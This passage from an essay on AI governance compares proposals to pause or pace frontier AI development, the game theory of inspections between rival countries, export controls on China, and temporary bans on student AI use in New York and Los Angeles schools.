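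A delay is also useful only if people do something with the time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of that time, whereas they can from today's. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that a speed limit can give people time to reduce a danger as well as to learn about it. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and said the delay had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

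On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and said developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The second proposal is a true gate. Downes (2026), writing under the same title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, but because the limits are expected to keep changing, how strict they are depends on whoever changes them.

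One measure for tracking progress is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely words. Perplexity can track general ability, but it can't replace tests for particular dangers, because two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how readily they help with an attack.

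| Proposal | What triggers it | Who decides | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Any attempt to develop it | The statement names nobody | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| *Coordinated Pausing* | A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | Developers, unless a law gives the power to a regulator | Developers meet safety thresholds |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing yet | The U.S. government, with other countries | Nothing to end |
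| Amodei's plan | A much more capable model for the wait; unacceptable risk for a block | Government, with licensed testers | A set number of days for the wait; a government decision for a block |
| OpenAI's proposal | A model approaches a capability threshold | Whoever sets the shared standards | The developer demonstrates its safeguards |

### Too weak, or too convenient?

People who want a ban object that these plans let companies keep building technology that the companies themselves say might escape control. The blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate" and argues that a company racing to set a good example also makes others race. If safety depends on a discovery that nobody has made, 90 more days of careful work may not produce it. Amodei replies that careful choices can make the risks very small,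 and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Outsiders can't check that promise, because Amodei's essay doesn't say what result would lead the company to that conclusion.

Mowshowitz does support two of Amodei's safeguards. States could pass stricter laws than the federal one in most areas, and a company that complied with the law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

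David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, makes the opposite objection and calls the plan "regulatory capture". He argues that big companies can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses are now making. This objection is strong against a law that covers every model, but much weaker against one that covers only the few companies training frontier models, which is what Amodei describes. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter. A law that exempted those models would not address that danger.

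In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first proposed slowing it. A rule that delays everyone equally can protect whoever is ahead. This is a reason to keep companies from writing the thresholds or choosing their own testers, but it does not show that the thresholds are unnecessary. Amodei also says that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

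The United States has so far relied mostly on self-regulation. The leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. By early December, according to VandeHei and Allen, there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

### Rivals and inspections

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Companies could agree to slow down together, but Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

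Governments face the same problem with each other. Suppose two countries each gain 3 units if both pace their AI development and 1 unit if both race. A country that secretly races while the other complies gains 4 if it goes undetected, but if inspectors catch it, the agreement collapses and both get 1. A country then gains by cheating only if the chance of detection is below one in three, so even fairly poor inspections would sustain the agreement. But if a secret lead were worth 20 units, because it would bring lasting military dominance, inspectors would need about an 89% chance of catching the cheating. Governments that expect superintelligence to give a decisive advantage will therefore find an agreement hardest to trust.

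A large training run is relatively hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips, big buildings and a great deal of electricity, all of which inspectors can look for. It is much harder to tell from outside whether a data centre is answering customers' questions or using a new model to design the next one. Amodei's waiting period would therefore need inspectors inside the company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. American companies might accept this under American law, but it is hard to imagine China admitting American evaluators to its laboratories, or the United States admitting Chinese ones.

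To address Chinese competition, Amodei proposes slowing China as well, with stricter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, blocks on remote access to data centres, and better protection for model weights. If American companies were nine months ahead and pacing reduced their lead by three months a year, the lead would last three years, or longer if the controls worked. But the controls could also make an agreement harder to reach by giving China reason to think that pacing is meant to keep the US ahead. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) points to the same difficulty in its title. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could shorten a delay like the one in the Medicare case but would not limit what either side builds.

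A single country has limited power over a foreign developer. It can keep a product off its market or fine the seller, and the EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that offer models in Europe. But neither measure stops a company from training a model in its own country and using it internally, and no court order can recall weights that people have downloaded. Australia could tighten its own laws after the Medicare breach, but it would still need help from an American company or the American government to find out what the agent had done.

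### AI in schools

A ban is easier to run when one authority controls the place where it applies. New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest American school districts, restricted students' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools. Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026).

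Each district knows which students its rule covers and can lift the rule whenever it likes, without having to define superintelligence or inspect a foreign data centre. A mistaken ban would still do some harm, especially to a child who has nobody at home to explain fractions, but a student who misses a year of AI tutoring can start the next autumn. The rule is harder to enforce after school, when students can use the same tools on their own phones.

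The evidence on how AI affects learning is thin enough to make a temporary restriction on student use reasonable. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports that a Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, although neither use helped consistently. That difference is a reason to restrict AI that does students' work more tightly than AI that explains or gives practice, but a ban on all student use restricts both equally.

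The terms of review matter more than the length of the ban, because a district that keeps AI out of every classroom learns nothing about how its own students would use it. Each district could set a review date and name the results that would change its policy, such as better scores on tests taken without AI. A trial could randomly assign classes of 25 to work with or without an AI tutor. If pupils in the same class tended to get similar results, the district might need about 290 classes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of a tenth of a standard deviation, a small but useful gain. That is around 14,500 students, less than 2% of New York's enrolment, so the city could run the trial and keep the ban almost everywhere else.
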